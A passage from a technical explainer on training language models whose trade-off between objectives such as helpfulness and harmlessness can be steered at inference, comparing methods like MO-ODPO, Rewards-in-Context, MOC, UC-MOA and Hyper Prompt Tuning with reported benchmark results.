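| ODPO Soups | Average the parameters of specialists trained by online DPO | Not dominated |
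| Prompted reinforcement learning | Same text prefix as MO-ODPO | Dominated, and less steerable |
| Rewards-in-Context | Target scores in the prompt | Dominated |

The pattern held for both tasks and both model sizes. ODPO Soups was not dominated, because its specialist models reached the highest score on each individual objective. Gupta and colleagues still judged its trade-offs worse than MO-ODPO's, because each specialist did poorly on the objective it had not trained on. ODPO Soups might be the better choice for a developer whose users mostly want one extreme or the other.

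The comparison with prompted reinforcement learning is the most informative about text prefixes, because both methods used the same input format. MO-ODPO's results were evenly spaced along its front, while those of reinforcement learning were less so, so the format alone does not determine how well a model follows its weights. The experiment cannot show which part of the training made the difference, because the two algorithms differ in several ways and one may have been better tuned than the other.

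The gap was smaller in a second evaluation. Gupta and colleagues had Gemini 1.0 Ultra, a larger language model, compare 1,000 responses from each method at weights of (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8). It judged each pair in both orders, and only consistent verdicts counted. MO-ODPO won more often than each alternative, by 3 to 15 percentage points, but its win rate was lowest against prompted reinforcement learning. These verdicts are useful because the policies had not been trained on them, whereas the fronts were measured with the same reward models used in training. But the evaluation covered only two weightings, so it provides little evidence about the settings in between.

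In one published example, a user asks how to get a job as a bank teller with a fake identity. With 80% of the weight on helpfulness, the MO-ODPO model advised against it and explained the risks, while the model trained by reinforcement learning went on to recommend a fake résumé. With 80% on harmlessness, the MO-ODPO model refused but mentioned the possible penalties, while the other model only refused. The MO-ODPO model's answers changed less between the two settings, and both were arguably better, so a large change in the response is not by itself a good sign. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the weights guide the outcome but do not guarantee it.

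### Training on the best of sixteen responses

Directional Preference Alignment reaches a similar result without DPO or reinforcement learning. For each prompt, Wang, Lin and colleagues sampled five directions, had the model write 16 responses under each, and kept the highest-scoring response for each direction. They then fine-tuned the model on the kept responses with ordinary supervised learning, writing the direction into the system prompt. The model learns what the numbers mean much as it does in MO-ODPO. When the scoring formula puts more weight against verbosity, the response used for training tends to be shorter.

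This procedure needs a model that already varies its responses, because if all 16 responses are long, the best one will be long too. Wang, Lin and colleagues therefore started with a model trained on target scores and used it to write the first batch. They ran four rounds at about 60 GPU hours each, alternating between two halves of the prompts so that the model never wrote responses to prompts it had just trained on. Original responses from the dataset made up about 15% of each round's data, to limit how much the model forgot.

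When the reward model used in training scored responses to 2,000 held-out prompts, the resulting seven-billion-parameter model dominated both its supervised starting point and a DPO-trained version of the same base model. Each round also improved on the one before. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a public benchmark judged by GPT-4 Turbo, the model was only competitive with the DPO version. Wang, Lin and colleagues suggest that their reward model and GPT-4 Turbo rate responses differently. If so, some of the advantage on the first test came from fitting the reward model closely.

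### When the weights have no useful effect

A policy can ignore its prefix and still write good responses. The clearest symptom is that reversing the weights leaves the text unchanged.

In *Conditioned Language Policy*, Wang, Kidambi and colleagues (2024) mainly studied a method that uses the weights to set a model's parameters, but they also trained a model with typed weights for comparison. The task was to summarize news articles, with one reward for factual accuracy and another, ROUGE, for similarity to a reference summary. Given an article about the disc jockey Dave Cash, the model with typed weights wrote the same sentence at (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8). Both times it called him Kenny and placed his first broadcast on the BBC instead of in Canada. Putting 80% of the weight on accuracy did not correct either error. The wording changed slightly at (0.5, 0.5), so the digits had some influence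 on the text, but not one that matched their meaning.

One example could be bad luck, so a developer should repeat the test on many prompts. Wang, Lin and colleagues provide broader but less direct evidence. They trained a two-billion-parameter model with harmlessness as a third objective and compared it with a DPO model on groups of test prompts. The weight on verbosity was zero throughout:

| Helpfulness weight | Harmlessness weight | Win rate on safety prompts | Win rate on chat prompts |
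|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 0.71 | 63.9% | 56.2% |
| 0.79 | 0.61 | 67.2% | 44.6% |
| 0.87 | 0.50 | 65.6% | 46.2% |
| 0.92 | 0.38 | 65.9% | 36.9% |
| 0.97 | 0.26 | 65.8% | 45.9% |
| 0.99 | 0.13 | 66.2% | 47.5% |
| 1.00 | 0.00 | 66.7% | 46.8% |

If the harmlessness weight worked as intended, the safety scores should fall from the top of the table to the bottom. They hardly change, and the lowest score is at the highest harmlessness weight. Wang, Lin and colleagues present the table as evidence that some directions match or beat DPO. It supports that claim, but it gives no evidence that the weight controls safety. The judge was a general-purpose reward model rather than the harmlessness score used in training, so the weights may have changed something the judge does not measure.

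### Collapse to one or two kinds of response

In other failures, the text varies but the trade-off between objectives stays the same, so the average scores for all 11 weightings bunch together on a plot. Wang, Kidambi and colleagues saw this with typed weights in a model of 60 million parameters, whose results shrank to a single point. The results of a model with 770 million parameters spread out much better on the same pair of objectives. But the spread also changed unpredictably from one pair to another, so a larger model did not guarantee a good spread. All of these models are tiny by current standards. Lee and colleagues report that their model, also trained with typed weights, did cover the range of trade-offs.

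A policy can also collapse to two kinds of response. Gupta and colleagues saw this on Anthropic-HH when they chose an alpha that made most training weights extreme. The policy gave either helpful or harmless responses and could not balance the two. On TL;DR, when alpha put most weights near an even split, the responses clustered around a single trade-off. The researchers avoided both problems by tuning alpha for each task.

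A collapse to two kinds of response is harder to detect from averages. If a policy answers half of all prompts fully and refuses the other half, its average scores fall in the middle of the range, just as they would if every response were balanced. If the share of refusals rises steadily with the harmlessness weight, the points on the plot may also look evenly spaced. A histogram of the individual scores at (0.5, 0.5) would reveal the problem by showing two peaks instead of one.

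### How the wording changes the result

Wang, Kidambi and colleagues wrote each weight five times in the prefix to help the model attend to it. For weights of 0.4 and 0.6, the prefix read "factuality: 0.4 0.4 0.4 0.4 0.4", followed by five copies of 0.6 for ROUGE. They report that repetition helped and that five copies worked reasonably well, but that more copies did not always help more. The repeated numbers add no information, so a model that used the prefix reliably would not need them.

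They give no measurements for the different numbers of copies, so the size of the effect is unknown. The way they assigned weights to batches may also have made the prefix harder to learn. They drew one weight vector for each batch of 32 examples, which suited their main method, and did the same for typed weights to keep the comparison fair. Gupta and colleagues draw a new vector for each prompt. When a whole batch shares one prefix, an update can improve the reward by shifting the policy's responses under every prefix, and the next batch may shift them back. A batch with mixed weights forces the model to use the digits to tell the examples apart. This explanation is a conjecture, but a developer could easily test it by drawing separate weights for each prompt.

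The wording of the prompt also includes the names of the objectives. A pretrained model has seen "factuality" and "harmless" in many contexts and may already respond to them in roughly the right way, but it has probably seen "rouge" more often as the word for make-up than as the name of a metric. The descriptions that Lee and colleagues add after their percentages could help in the same way, which makes it harder to attribute the results to the percentages alone. The cleanest check is to train a second model without the descriptions and see whether its front shrinks. Removing them only at inference would also give the model a format it had not trained on, and the two effects would be hard to separate.

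That last problem applies to any change of format. A policy trained on "Helpfulness: 0.8" may respond differently to "80% helpful" or to the same fields in reverse order. A developer can avoid this by giving users sliders and having the application write the prefix, but users can still type their own. A pupil in the opening classroom example could add "Helpfulness: 1.0, Harmlessness: 0.0" to a question, and a policy that had only received one prefix at a time might follow either the pupil's prefix or the application's.

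### Long prompts

The prefix may receive little attention when the rest of the prompt is long. Attention is how transformer layers mix information between tokens: each token takes a weighted average over the tokens it can draw on. These attention weights sum to 1, so a longer prompt leaves less for each token on average. If attention were spread evenly, a 12-token prefix would receive 29% of it before a 30-token question and 0.4% before a 3,000-token document. Trained models concentrate their attention on the tokens that matter, so the real loss should be much smaller, but a model trained only on short prompts has not been trained to find the prefix in a long one.

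The evidence for this kind of dilution is indirect. Wang, Kidambi and colleagues found that repeating the weights helped on a task where a whole news article follows the prefix, as expected if the article diluted a single copy. More copies should then have helped more, at least up to a point, but the benefit grew only unevenly. They did not vary the length of the article, which would have tested dilution directly.

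A developer can run that test without retraining the policy. The developer takes questions on which the policy gives clearly different responses at (1, 0) and (0, 1), adds progressively longer documents that do not affect the answer, and measures the difference in scores at each length. If the difference shrinks as the documents get longer, the likely remedies are to include long prompts in the training data or to repeat the weights after the document and train the policy on prompts in that format.

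## Writing target scores into the prompt instead of weights

In a prompt, "Harmlessness: 0.8" can be either a weight or a target score. A weight sets how much harmlessness counts relative to the other objectives, while a target score is the score that the harmlessness reward model should give the response. The main advantage of target scores is that a developer can train the policy with ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

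### When no response has the requested scores

In the earlier example, response A scored 0.9 on helpfulness and 0.3 on harmlessness, B scored 0.5 and 0.8, and D scored 0.65 and 0.5. Suppose the policy can write only these three. Every weight vector has a best response (or a tie). If 0.8 of the weight is on harmlessness, the best response is B. Target scores, however, can describe a response that the policy can't write. If a user asks for 0.9 on helpfulness and 0.8 on harmlessness, A meets the first target and B meets the second, but no response meets both.

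The request also doesn't specify which miss is least bad. By total shortfall, B is closest at 0.4, followed by A at 0.5 and D at 0.55. By squared distance, D is closest at 0.1525, followed by B at 0.16 and A at 0.25. A trained policy's choice depends on how it generalizes from the requests in its training data, and the user cannot know that in advance.

Targets can also be too low. A user who asks for scores of 0.4 and 0.7 is asking for response C, although B scores higher on both objectives. But a request for 0.65 and 0.5 selects D, which no weights would select, so targets can reach the parts of a front that bend inwards.

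### SteerLM

SteerLM, which Dong and colleagues introduced in 2023, is an early form of this approach. People rate responses on attributes such as quality, humour and helpfulness, and the developer trains a model to predict those ratings. This model then rates the responses in larger datasets, and the developer fine-tunes a language model on those responses with the ratings in the prompt. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) describes an optional last stage in which the language model also trains on new responses it has written. *HelpSteer* (2023) used a 13-billion-parameter model to predict nine attributes, each rated from 0 to 4, for training a 70-billion-parameter model.

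The method has two weaknesses. First, *HelpSteer2* (2024) points out that the original training does not explicitly make responses match the requested ratings. SteerLM 2.0 addresses this by having the trained model write several responses to each prompt, then training it towards those that better reflect the request. Second, plain supervised training does not penalize the model for drifting from the original. The version of SteerLM in *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* drifted far and reached a very large perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is to a language model. The format is still used as a baseline, for example in *Steerable by Design* (2026).

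### How Rewards-in-Context builds its training data

Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Rewards-in-Context*, replaced the ratings with reward-model scores and added a way to serve users who supply weights. The first stage needs only a dataset of prompts and responses:

1. Score every response with every reward model.
2. Rescale the scores on each objective to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and round them to one decimal place.
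3. Write the scores after the prompt, each preceded by a marker for its objective.
4. Fine-tune the model to predict the response from this longer prompt.

If a response is 1.2 standard deviations more helpful than average and 0.5 less harmless, its prompt ends with the helpfulness marker and 1.2, then the harmlessness marker and −0.5. The loss is the usual one for supervised fine-tuning, with the scores as extra context:

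$$L = -\sum_i \log \pi_\theta\big(y_i \mid x,\, r_1(x,y), \dots, r_N(x,y),\, y_{<i}\big)$$

Here y_i is the i-th token of the response and y_{<i} stands for the tokens before it.

Bad responses are useful training data in this scheme. A useless answer labeled with a helpfulness score of −2.0 is a correct example of that score, so the developer does not have to filter the data or collect pairs of better and worse responses.

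With unlimited data and a perfect fit, the model would reproduce the dataset's responses with the requested scores, in the proportions in which they occur. The loss does not reward higher scores, so any responses better than those in the data have to come from extrapolation. This matters because most responses in the dialogue dataset have middling scores on both objectives, and few lie near the front.

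### Adding online rounds

Yang and colleagues fill this gap with responses from the model itself. They draw 20,000 training prompts and set the target scores for each to the maximum on every objective except one, which gets a random value. The model writes a response, and the reward models score it.

The next training prompt contains the scores the response achieved instead of the ones originally requested. If the original prompt specified 4.0 and 1.3 but the response scored 1.6 and 0.9, the new prompt lists 1.6 and 0.9, so a response that missed its targets becomes a correct example. The developer then keeps only responses above the 70th percentile on at least one objective, mixes in some of the original data, and fine-tunes the model again.

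Two such rounds moved the front outwards in both dialogue and summarization. Most of the improvement came from training on new responses. The filter added only a little, and the original data made no significant difference.

### Converting weights into target scores

When a user supplies weights, the application must convert them into target scores. The obvious conversion is linear. If an objective's scores run from r_min to r_max, a weight of w_i gives the target r_min + w_i(r_max − r_min).

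Yang and colleagues derive an alternative from a simplified model of the trade-off. Let z_i be the position of objective i within its range, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. The conversion chooses the positions that

$$\text{maximize } \sum_i w_i z_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Big(\sum_i z_i^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p} \le 1$$

The constraint represents the limit on what the model can achieve on all objectives together, and p sets its shape. For p greater than 1 and finite, the solution and the resulting target are

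$$z_i = \frac{w_i^{1/(p-1)}}{\big(\sum_j w_j^{\,p/(p-1)}\big)^{1/p}}, \qquad R_i = r_i^{\min} + z_i\,\big(r_i^{\max} - r_i^{\min}\big)$$

With p = 2 and two objectives, the assumed front is a quarter circle, and the formula divides each weight by the square root of the sum of squared weights. As p grows, the front bulges towards the corner where both objectives are at their maximum. At p = ∞ it reaches the corner, and the best request is the maximum score on every objective, whatever the weights.

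That would make the weights useless, so Yang and colleagues modify the rule. An objective whose weight is at least 1/N, where N is the number of objectives, gets the maximum, and any other gets z_i = N·w_i. They use this version in their main experiments. It is more a heuristic than a consequence of the theory, because the user's weights now change the model's assumed limits as well as the goal.

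Take weights of 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.2 on harmlessness, with scores from −4 to 4. The linear rule gives 0.8 × 8 − 4 = 2.4 and 0.2 × 8 − 4 = −2.4. For p = 2, the square root of 0.64 + 0.04 is about 0.825, so the positions are 0.970 and 0.243, and the targets are 3.8 and −2.1. The modified rule gives the maximum of 4.0 for helpfulness and 2 × 0.2 × 8 − 4 = −0.8 for harmlessness. At other weights, the rules compare as follows:

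| Rule | Targets at (0.8, 0.2) | Targets at (0.5, 0.5) | Targets at (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2.4 and −2.4 | 0.0 and 0.0 | 4.0 and −4.0 |
| p = 2 | 3.8 and −2.1 | 1.7 and 1.7 | 4.0 and −4.0 |
| Modified p = ∞ | 4.0 and −0.8 | 4.0 and 4.0 | 4.0 and −4.0 |

In the experiments, the last two rules performed about equally well, and both beat the linear one. The linear rule may do worse because, as the middle column shows, it sets only average target scores on both objectives for a user who cares equally about them, although the model could do better.

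### What the conversion takes for granted

The formula needs a known range for each score. The highest and lowest scores in a dataset can be outliers, so Yang and colleagues instead draw 50,000 random numbers from a normal distribution and use the extremes, which are generally around ±4. If the real scores were normally distributed, only about five of the dataset's 160,000 responses would reach 4.0 on a given objective, and almost certainly none would reach it on two conflicting objectives. The modified rule nevertheless sets both targets at this level for every user with even weights.

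Such a request can still work, because the conversion mainly relies on higher requested scores producing higher achieved ones. Yang and colleagues found that they did when the model was trained on a single objective. Requesting a score of 4.0 can therefore raise the score without the response actually reaching 4.0. But the formula also assumes that achieved scores rise linearly with requested ones and that the same limits apply to every prompt. Neither assumption can be quite right, since a question about baking bread has few harmful answers to trade against helpful ones.

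The last column of the table shows a less obvious problem. All three rules turn a weight of 0 on helpfulness into a request for the least helpful response in the range, whereas in a weighted sum that weight means helpfulness does not matter. One published example uses the same question about a bank job and a fake identity from the MO-ODPO results. With all the weight on helpfulness, the model recommended getting a fake driver's license and birth certificate. With even weights, it gave ordinary advice on applying for a job. With all the weight on harmlessness, it asked what a fake identity was and said it did not understand. Yang and colleagues observe that such replies are common at this setting, and the target of −4.0 for helpfulness may be part of the reason.

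The same property creates a safety risk. Setting a target of −4.0 on harmlessness instructs the model to produce harmful output, whereas a weight of 0 would only stop penalizing it. Yang and colleagues warn that malicious users could set harmful targets and recommend additional checks and filters.

### What supervised training saves, and where it fails

The savings are large. For two objectives in dialogue, with Llama-2 7B as the base model, Yang and colleagues report these training times:

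| Method | GPU hours |
|---|---|
| Separate reinforcement learning for 5 weightings | 1,477.1 |
| Rewarded Soups (2 specialists) | 622.7 |
| Rewards-in-Context, no online rounds | 54.0 |
| Rewards-in-Context, two online rounds | 153.2 |

Training the single model took about half as long as one reinforcement-learning run, even with two online rounds. Its front was also better than those of both alternatives in dialogue and summarization. An extra objective adds little work, since the developer just scores the data with one more reward model and lengthens the prompts slightly. Later comparisons, including the MO-ODPO results, have been less favourable.

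The method performed poorly when two objectives were positively correlated. Yang and colleagues tried two reward models trained on very similar data, whose scores had a correlation of 0.60, and found no clear Pareto front. They suggest that the model learned the correlation and mostly followed one score while ignoring the other. Converting weights to target scores probably made this worse, because weights of (1, 0) become targets of 4.0 for one reward model and −4.0 for the other, even though their scores usually rise and fall together.

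Target scores also tie the prompt to particular reward models. A target of 1.2 means 1.2 standard deviations above the mean of one reward model's scores on one dataset. If the developer replaces that reward model, the target no longer matches the scale in use, and the developer has to rescore the responses and retrain the policy. A policy trained on weights also depends on its reward models, but the weights users enter do not refer to those models' scales. A later section covers a test in which Rewards-in-Context collapsed with new reward models.

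### Multi-Objective Control

He and colleagues, whose simulated fisherman appeared earlier, use the user's numbers as weights and as targets at once. In Multi-Objective Control (MOC), the prompt opens with a marker for each objective followed by its weight, so no conversion is necessary. Training then maximizes

$$c_1 \sum_k w_k J_k \;-\; c_2 \max\!\big(0,\; \mathrm{MSE}(\bar R(w),\, w) - 0.1\big)$$

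J_k is the PPO objective for reward k, and R̄(w) is the list of the policy's average rewards under weights w. MSE is the mean squared error between these rewards and the weights. The penalty is zero unless this error exceeds 0.1.

The comparison only makes sense if rewards and weights are on similar scales. MOC subtracts the running mean from each reward, divides by twice the standard deviation and adds 1, so an average response scores 1 on every objective. Under weights of (0.8, 0.2), that response's error is (0.2² + 0.8²)/2 = 0.34, well over the threshold.

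On this scale, a weight of 0.8 on the first reward sets a target 0.4 standard deviations below average, and a weight of 0.2 on the second sets one 1.6 below. For an average response, the penalty therefore pushes both rewards down, the second four times as hard, while the weighted sum pushes both up, the first four times as hard. If the two parts counted equally, together they would raise the first reward and lower the second. This should spread the results along the front, but it again turns a low weight into a request for a low score.

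The coefficients c₁ and c₂ are non-negative and sum to 1. MOC recalculates them at each step to find an update that improves both parts of the goal. Doing this exactly would require several compute-intensive passes through the model, so He and colleagues derive an approximation from quantities that PPO already computes. This keeps the amount of computation close to that of training on one objective. MOC is still reinforcement learning, so it is more complex than supervised training.

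### How well MOC follows the weights

He and colleagues trained Llama-2 7B at 11 settings spaced 0.1 apart and compared it with three alternatives. They report Kendall's tau as well as hypervolume. Tau is 1 if the achieved trade-offs are in the same order as the weights and around 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

| Method | Hypervolume, humour and helpfulness | Hypervolume, harmlessness and helpfulness | Tau, humour and helpfulness | Tau, harmlessness and helpfulness |
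|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOC | 14.18 | 10.22 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 6.69 | 9.26 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Separate reinforcement learning | 6.77 | 9.05 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Rewarded Soups | 6.10 | 8.91 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

The advantage in hypervolume is very large for humour and about 10% for harmlessness. A tau of 0.78 means that Rewards-in-Context put 6 of the 55 pairs of settings in the wrong order. Rewarded Soups also scored almost perfectly, so putting the settings in the correct order is not a demanding test. Tau also does not measure whether the steps between settings are even. The comparison comes from MOC's developers, relies on reward-model scores and does not include MO-ODPO.

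Control was weaker with three objectives. Tau averaged 0.66 for MOC and 0.33 for Rewards-in-Context, though MOC's tau for helpfulness was only 0.51. Hypervolume was 50.3 for MOC and 27.6 for Rewards-in-Context.

He and colleagues also removed each part of the training goal in turn, using Qwen2.5-7B:

| Training goal | Hypervolume | Tau |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum and penalty | 10.91 | 0.96 |
| Weighted sum only | 6.33 | 0.56 |
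| Penalty only | 1.87 | 0.02 |

The penalty clearly helps, since a policy trained on the weighted sum alone followed the weights much less reliably. However, training with the penalty alone produced no control, even though that is the penalty's purpose. He et al. attribute this to the lack of direct reward optimization, but that explains the low hypervolume better than it explains the tau.

He and colleagues drew four random groups of weights between the trained settings. MOC had a tau of 1.00 in every group for both pairs of objectives, while Rewards-in-Context ranged from 0.60 to 1.00. The published responses are less impressive than these scores. Asked which fruits are good for someone with low potassium, with 97% of the weight on helpfulness, MOC listed bananas, berries, apples, oranges and grapes. He and colleagues prefer this to the rival method's advice to consult a doctor, but berries,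 apples and grapes are all fairly low in potassium.

### Replacing the numbers with symbols

Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *UC-MOA*, object to putting any numeric targets in the prompt. They argue that Rewards-in-Context works only if the model can distinguish small differences between numbers, which language models often do badly. They cite earlier research on this weakness but don't report testing whether a model trained on target scores misinterprets them. Fine-tuning reduces the weakness considerably, as the discussion of digit tokenization showed. MOC's perfect ordering with typed decimals is further evidence that a trained model can use them.

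UC-MOA instead prompts the model with a single symbol for a utility function, which turns a response's scores on all objectives into one number. Cheng and colleagues build a library of about ten such functions, each a small neural network. They constrain the networks so that a higher score on any objective always raises the utility, and train them to differ from one another as much as possible. The functions can be curved, so one might give extra utility to a balance between humour and helpfulness, which a weighted sum cannot do.

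To label a training response, they calculate its utility under every function and rank it against the rest of the dataset. The response gets the symbol of the function under which it ranks highest. In their example, a response about merging onto a motorway scored −0.85 on harmlessness and 0.63 on helpfulness. Its rank ranged from the 25th percentile under one function to the 68th under another, whose symbol it received. They then run supervised fine-tuning and online rounds, much as in Rewards-in-Context.

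This labelling loses some information about quality. A poor response gets the same symbol as an excellent response of the same type, because the symbol only identifies the function that ranks the response highest, even if that rank is only the 20th percentile. Numeric scores in the prompt would distinguish the two. UC-MOA relies on filtering in the online rounds to favour better responses.

When a user supplies weights, the application converts them into target scores with a linear rule, calculates the utility of those targets under each function, and puts the symbol for the function with the highest utility in the prompt. The language model never receives the numbers, but the system still needs known reward ranges and depends on its particular reward models. The selection formula compares raw utilities, whereas the labelling used percentiles, so a function that gives high values to everything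 could be chosen too often. Instead of supplying weights, the user can score a few example responses, and the application picks the function that best matches those scores.

Cheng and colleagues report that UC-MOA produces better fronts than Rewards-in-Context and Rewarded Soups, and that it trains in 11.3 GPU hours on dialogue, against 20.3 for Rewards-in-Context. The symbols probably explain little of the time saved, because one symbol takes about as long to process as two short numbers. It is also hard to tell what improved the fronts, since UC-MOA changed both the input format and the utility functions. When Cheng and colleagues kept the symbols but made the functions linear, the fronts got worse, so at least part of the gain came from the functions. A cleaner test of the objection to numbers would change Rewards-in-Context only by replacing each rounded score with an arbitrary symbol.

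They also checked whether the model follows the symbol it is given. When they requested the ninth function, responses averaged a normalized utility of 0.68 under that function and between 0.49 and 0.58 under the other nine. The effect is clear, but this result covers only one symbol and one pair of objectives.

A finite set of symbols limits how finely users can adjust the policy. With ten functions, the policy has at most ten settings, so moving a slider from 0.60 to 0.65 may change nothing, and a further small move may switch to a different function. The model cannot interpolate between symbols because they have no order. Cheng and colleagues found that five functions gave slightly worse fronts than ten, and that fifteen gave no substantial improvement. Those tests used two objectives, for which weights in steps of one tenth allow only 11 settings, so ten symbols nearly match them. With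 five objectives, the same steps allow 1,001 settings, and ten symbols would leave most users with a trade-off they did not ask for.

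## Converting the weights into learned prefix embeddings

A developer can avoid the limits of a finite set of symbols by training a small network to compute embeddings from the weights, so that every weight vector produces its own input. Hyper Prompt Tuning, which Ren and colleagues use for language models, works this way and extends an older technique called prompt tuning.

### Prompt tuning

When a developer writes an instruction in front of a user's question, the first layer receives that instruction as a few extra rows of numbers. In prompt tuning, the developer trains the values in these rows directly instead of getting them from words, and leaves the model's own parameters frozen. Each trained row is called a virtual token, and the rows together are called a soft prompt. They need not match any word in the vocabulary. With k virtual tokens, n ordinary tokens and embeddings of width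 d, the first layer receives an array of k + n rows and d columns.

Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) introduced prompt tuning in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*. They tested it on T5, a family of Google language models, using eight language-understanding tasks. Five virtual tokens add only 20,480 trained numbers to the largest version, which has 11 billion parameters. Prompt tuning matched full fine-tuning at that size but fell behind it in smaller models. The largest model did well with a single virtual token, while most of the others needed more. Using more than 20 helped little at any size.

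The starting values matter too, at least in smaller models, where embeddings of real words worked better than random numbers. *How You Begin is How You Reason* (2026) describes starting training from the token embeddings of a whole phrase. For a weight-conditioned policy, the phrase could be "helpful and harmless". The trained vectors are hard to interpret, so a developer has to judge a soft prompt by the responses it produces. Lester and colleagues often still found the names of the possible answers in prompts that had started from those names, but could not otherwise interpret the learned prompts.

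A soft prompt also has limited influence on a frozen model's outputs. T5 was pretrained to fill gaps in text, so its outputs always began with a special marker. When only the soft prompt was trained, several mid-sized versions never learned to give a valid answer on many of the tasks. Further pretraining on ordinary text improved the results.

Prompt tuning by itself produces one fixed prefix per task. Training a separate prefix for each weighting would leave the same gaps as adding a separate token for each. Ren and colleagues point out that an existing multi-task version of prompt tuning also handles only a finite number of tasks.

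### How Hyper Prompt Tuning computes the prefix

Hyper Prompt Tuning makes the prefix a function of w:

1. Two small networks take w and produce two matrices, U and V.
2. Multiplying U by V gives a larger matrix, called the mask.
3. Each entry of the mask multiplies the matching entry of a trainable prefix block, P.
4. The resulting rows go in front of the prompt's embeddings, which already include their position vectors, and the whole array enters the first layer.

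In symbols, the prefix is

$$P(w) = \big(U(w)\,V(w)\big) \odot P$$

where ⊙ stands for entry-by-entry multiplication. Ren and colleagues used eight virtual tokens and gave the mask a rank of 4, which is the number of columns in U and rows in V. For GPT-2, whose embeddings have 768 numbers, and the eight-token question about hunting, the shapes are as follows:

| Item | Shape | Count of numbers |
|---|---|---|
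| Weight vector w | 2 | 2 |
| U(w) | 8 × 4 | 32 |
| V(w) | 4 × 768 | 3,072 |
| Mask | 8 × 768 | 6,144 |
| Trainable prefix block P | 8 × 768 | 6,144 |
| First layer's input | 16 × 768 | 12,288 |

Building the mask from two smaller matrices roughly halves the networks' output, from 6,144 numbers to 3,104. But every row of the mask is then a mixture of the same four rows, so the eight virtual tokens cannot vary independently.

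An invented case with two virtual tokens, rank 1 and three dimensions is small enough to work by hand. Suppose that the first network simply outputs w₁ and w₂ as a column, and the second outputs the row (1, 2w₁, 2w₂). For w = (0.7, 0.3), the mask is

$$\begin{bmatrix}0.7\\0.3\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}1 & 1.4 & 0.6\end{bmatrix}=\begin{bmatrix}0.70 & 0.98 & 0.42\\0.30 & 0.42 & 0.18\end{bmatrix}$$

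If the trained prefix block has the rows (2, 1, −1) and (1, −2, 3), the prefix is

$$\begin{bmatrix}0.70 & 0.98 & 0.42\\0.30 & 0.42 & 0.18\end{bmatrix}\odot\begin{bmatrix}2 & 1 & -1\\1 & -2 & 3\end{bmatrix}=\begin{bmatrix}1.40 & 0.98 & -0.42\\0.30 & -0.84 & 0.54\end{bmatrix}$$

These two rows would go in front of the prompt. With weights of (0.65, 0.35), they become (1.30, 0.845, −0.455) and (0.35, −0.91, 0.735), so every entry changes slightly.

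The path between settings is slightly curved. The middle number of the first row is 0.72 when the first weight is 0.6 and 0.98 when it is 0.7. At 0.65 the number is 0.845, just below the midpoint of 0.85. The plain projection described earlier, which adds p₁ and p₂ in proportion to the weights, would put it exactly at the midpoint. Trained networks can curve the path much more than these simple formulas do.

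### Any real weights, and what that costs

The networks compute the prefix by multiplying, adding and applying simple functions to numbers, not by looking it up in a table. This means 0.6537 is as valid an input as 0.65, and the developer can sample any weights during training without rounding them to tenths. The networks will also return a prefix for (2, −1), although they had no such weights in training, so the application has to check that the user's numbers are non-negative and sum to 1.

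*Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023), a survey of parameter-efficient fine-tuning methods, notes that soft prompts slow inference because they lengthen the input. Eight extra positions add little delay here, since weights written as text take up positions too. The application can also compute the prefix once for each setting and reuse it. Because all users share the same model parameters, the model can process requests with different weights in one batch. A bigger practical restriction is that the developer must insert embeddings directly, which a hosted model that accepts only text does not allow.

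### Why a smooth input does not guarantee smooth behaviour

A small change in w makes a small change in the prefix, and every later step in the transformer is continuous, so the next-token probabilities also change continuously. The text can still change abruptly. For example, suppose the policy always picks the most likely token. If "Sorry" has a probability of 50.1% at one setting of w and "Sure" has 50.1% at the next, the response switches from a refusal to a full answer, although the probabilities have barely changed.

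Sampling tokens in proportion to their probabilities avoids that jump, but the change can still be steep. In the earlier example with responses A and B, at a β of 0.1, raising the helpfulness weight from 0.5 to 0.6 took the ideal probability of A from 38% to 60%. At a β of 0.01, the same step takes it from under 1% to 98%. A network that reproduced this ideal policy perfectly would therefore go from almost never producing A to almost always producing it over a small change in the weight, even if its input varied smoothly.

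Smoothness also doesn't make the mapping correct. Before training, the two networks hold arbitrary values and already map w smoothly to a prefix unrelated to helpfulness. After training, the mask might barely depend on w, or it might have no effect on the layers' output. Ren and colleagues expect the trained model to be Pareto optimal at every weight vector only in the ideal case where the model has enough capacity and the front is smooth and convex (without inward bends).

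### Learning the weights from labelled pairs

COS-DPO trains the prefix without reward models. It uses stored pairs of responses, with a label for each objective marking the better response under that objective. At each training step, it draws a weight vector, computes the DPO loss for each objective's labels, and adds up the losses, each multiplied by its weight.

As in MO-ODPO, the policy learns about the weights only from pairs on which the objectives disagree. Suppose the first response is more helpful and the second more harmless. Let m be β times the difference between the two log-ratios in the DPO loss, so that a higher m favours the first response. The loss for this pair is

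$$-w_1 \log \sigma(m) - w_2 \log \sigma(-m)$$

and it is lowest when σ(m) = w₁. Weights of (0.7, 0.3) therefore aim for a σ(m) of 0.7, and even weights aim for 0.5, which leaves the original odds between the two responses unchanged. Each such pair gives the policy a graded target, whereas each label in MO-ODPO is all or nothing.

### Results on PKU-SafeRLHF

Ren and colleagues tested the method on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of 83,400 prompts, each with two responses labelled for helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained GPT-2 and Alpaca-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, on eight A100 graphics cards. They trained LoRA matrices alongside the prefix, whereas ordinary prompt tuning keeps the model completely frozen. This lets the layers adapt to the new input, which probably matters for a model as small as GPT-2.

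They compared the method with training a separate model for each of 11 weightings and with merging, which averages the parameters of two specialist models. Both baselines also used LoRA and eight virtual tokens, but those tokens did not depend on w.

| Method | Hypervolume, GPT-2 | Training time, GPT-2 (seconds) | Hypervolume, Alpaca-7B | Training time, Alpaca-7B (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
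| Hyper Prompt Tuning | 0.1942 | 1,397 | 0.1689 | 8,520 |
| Merged specialists | 0.1840 | 2,756 | 0.1427 | 17,139 |
| Separate training | 0.1767 | 15,149 | 0.1687 | 94,156 |

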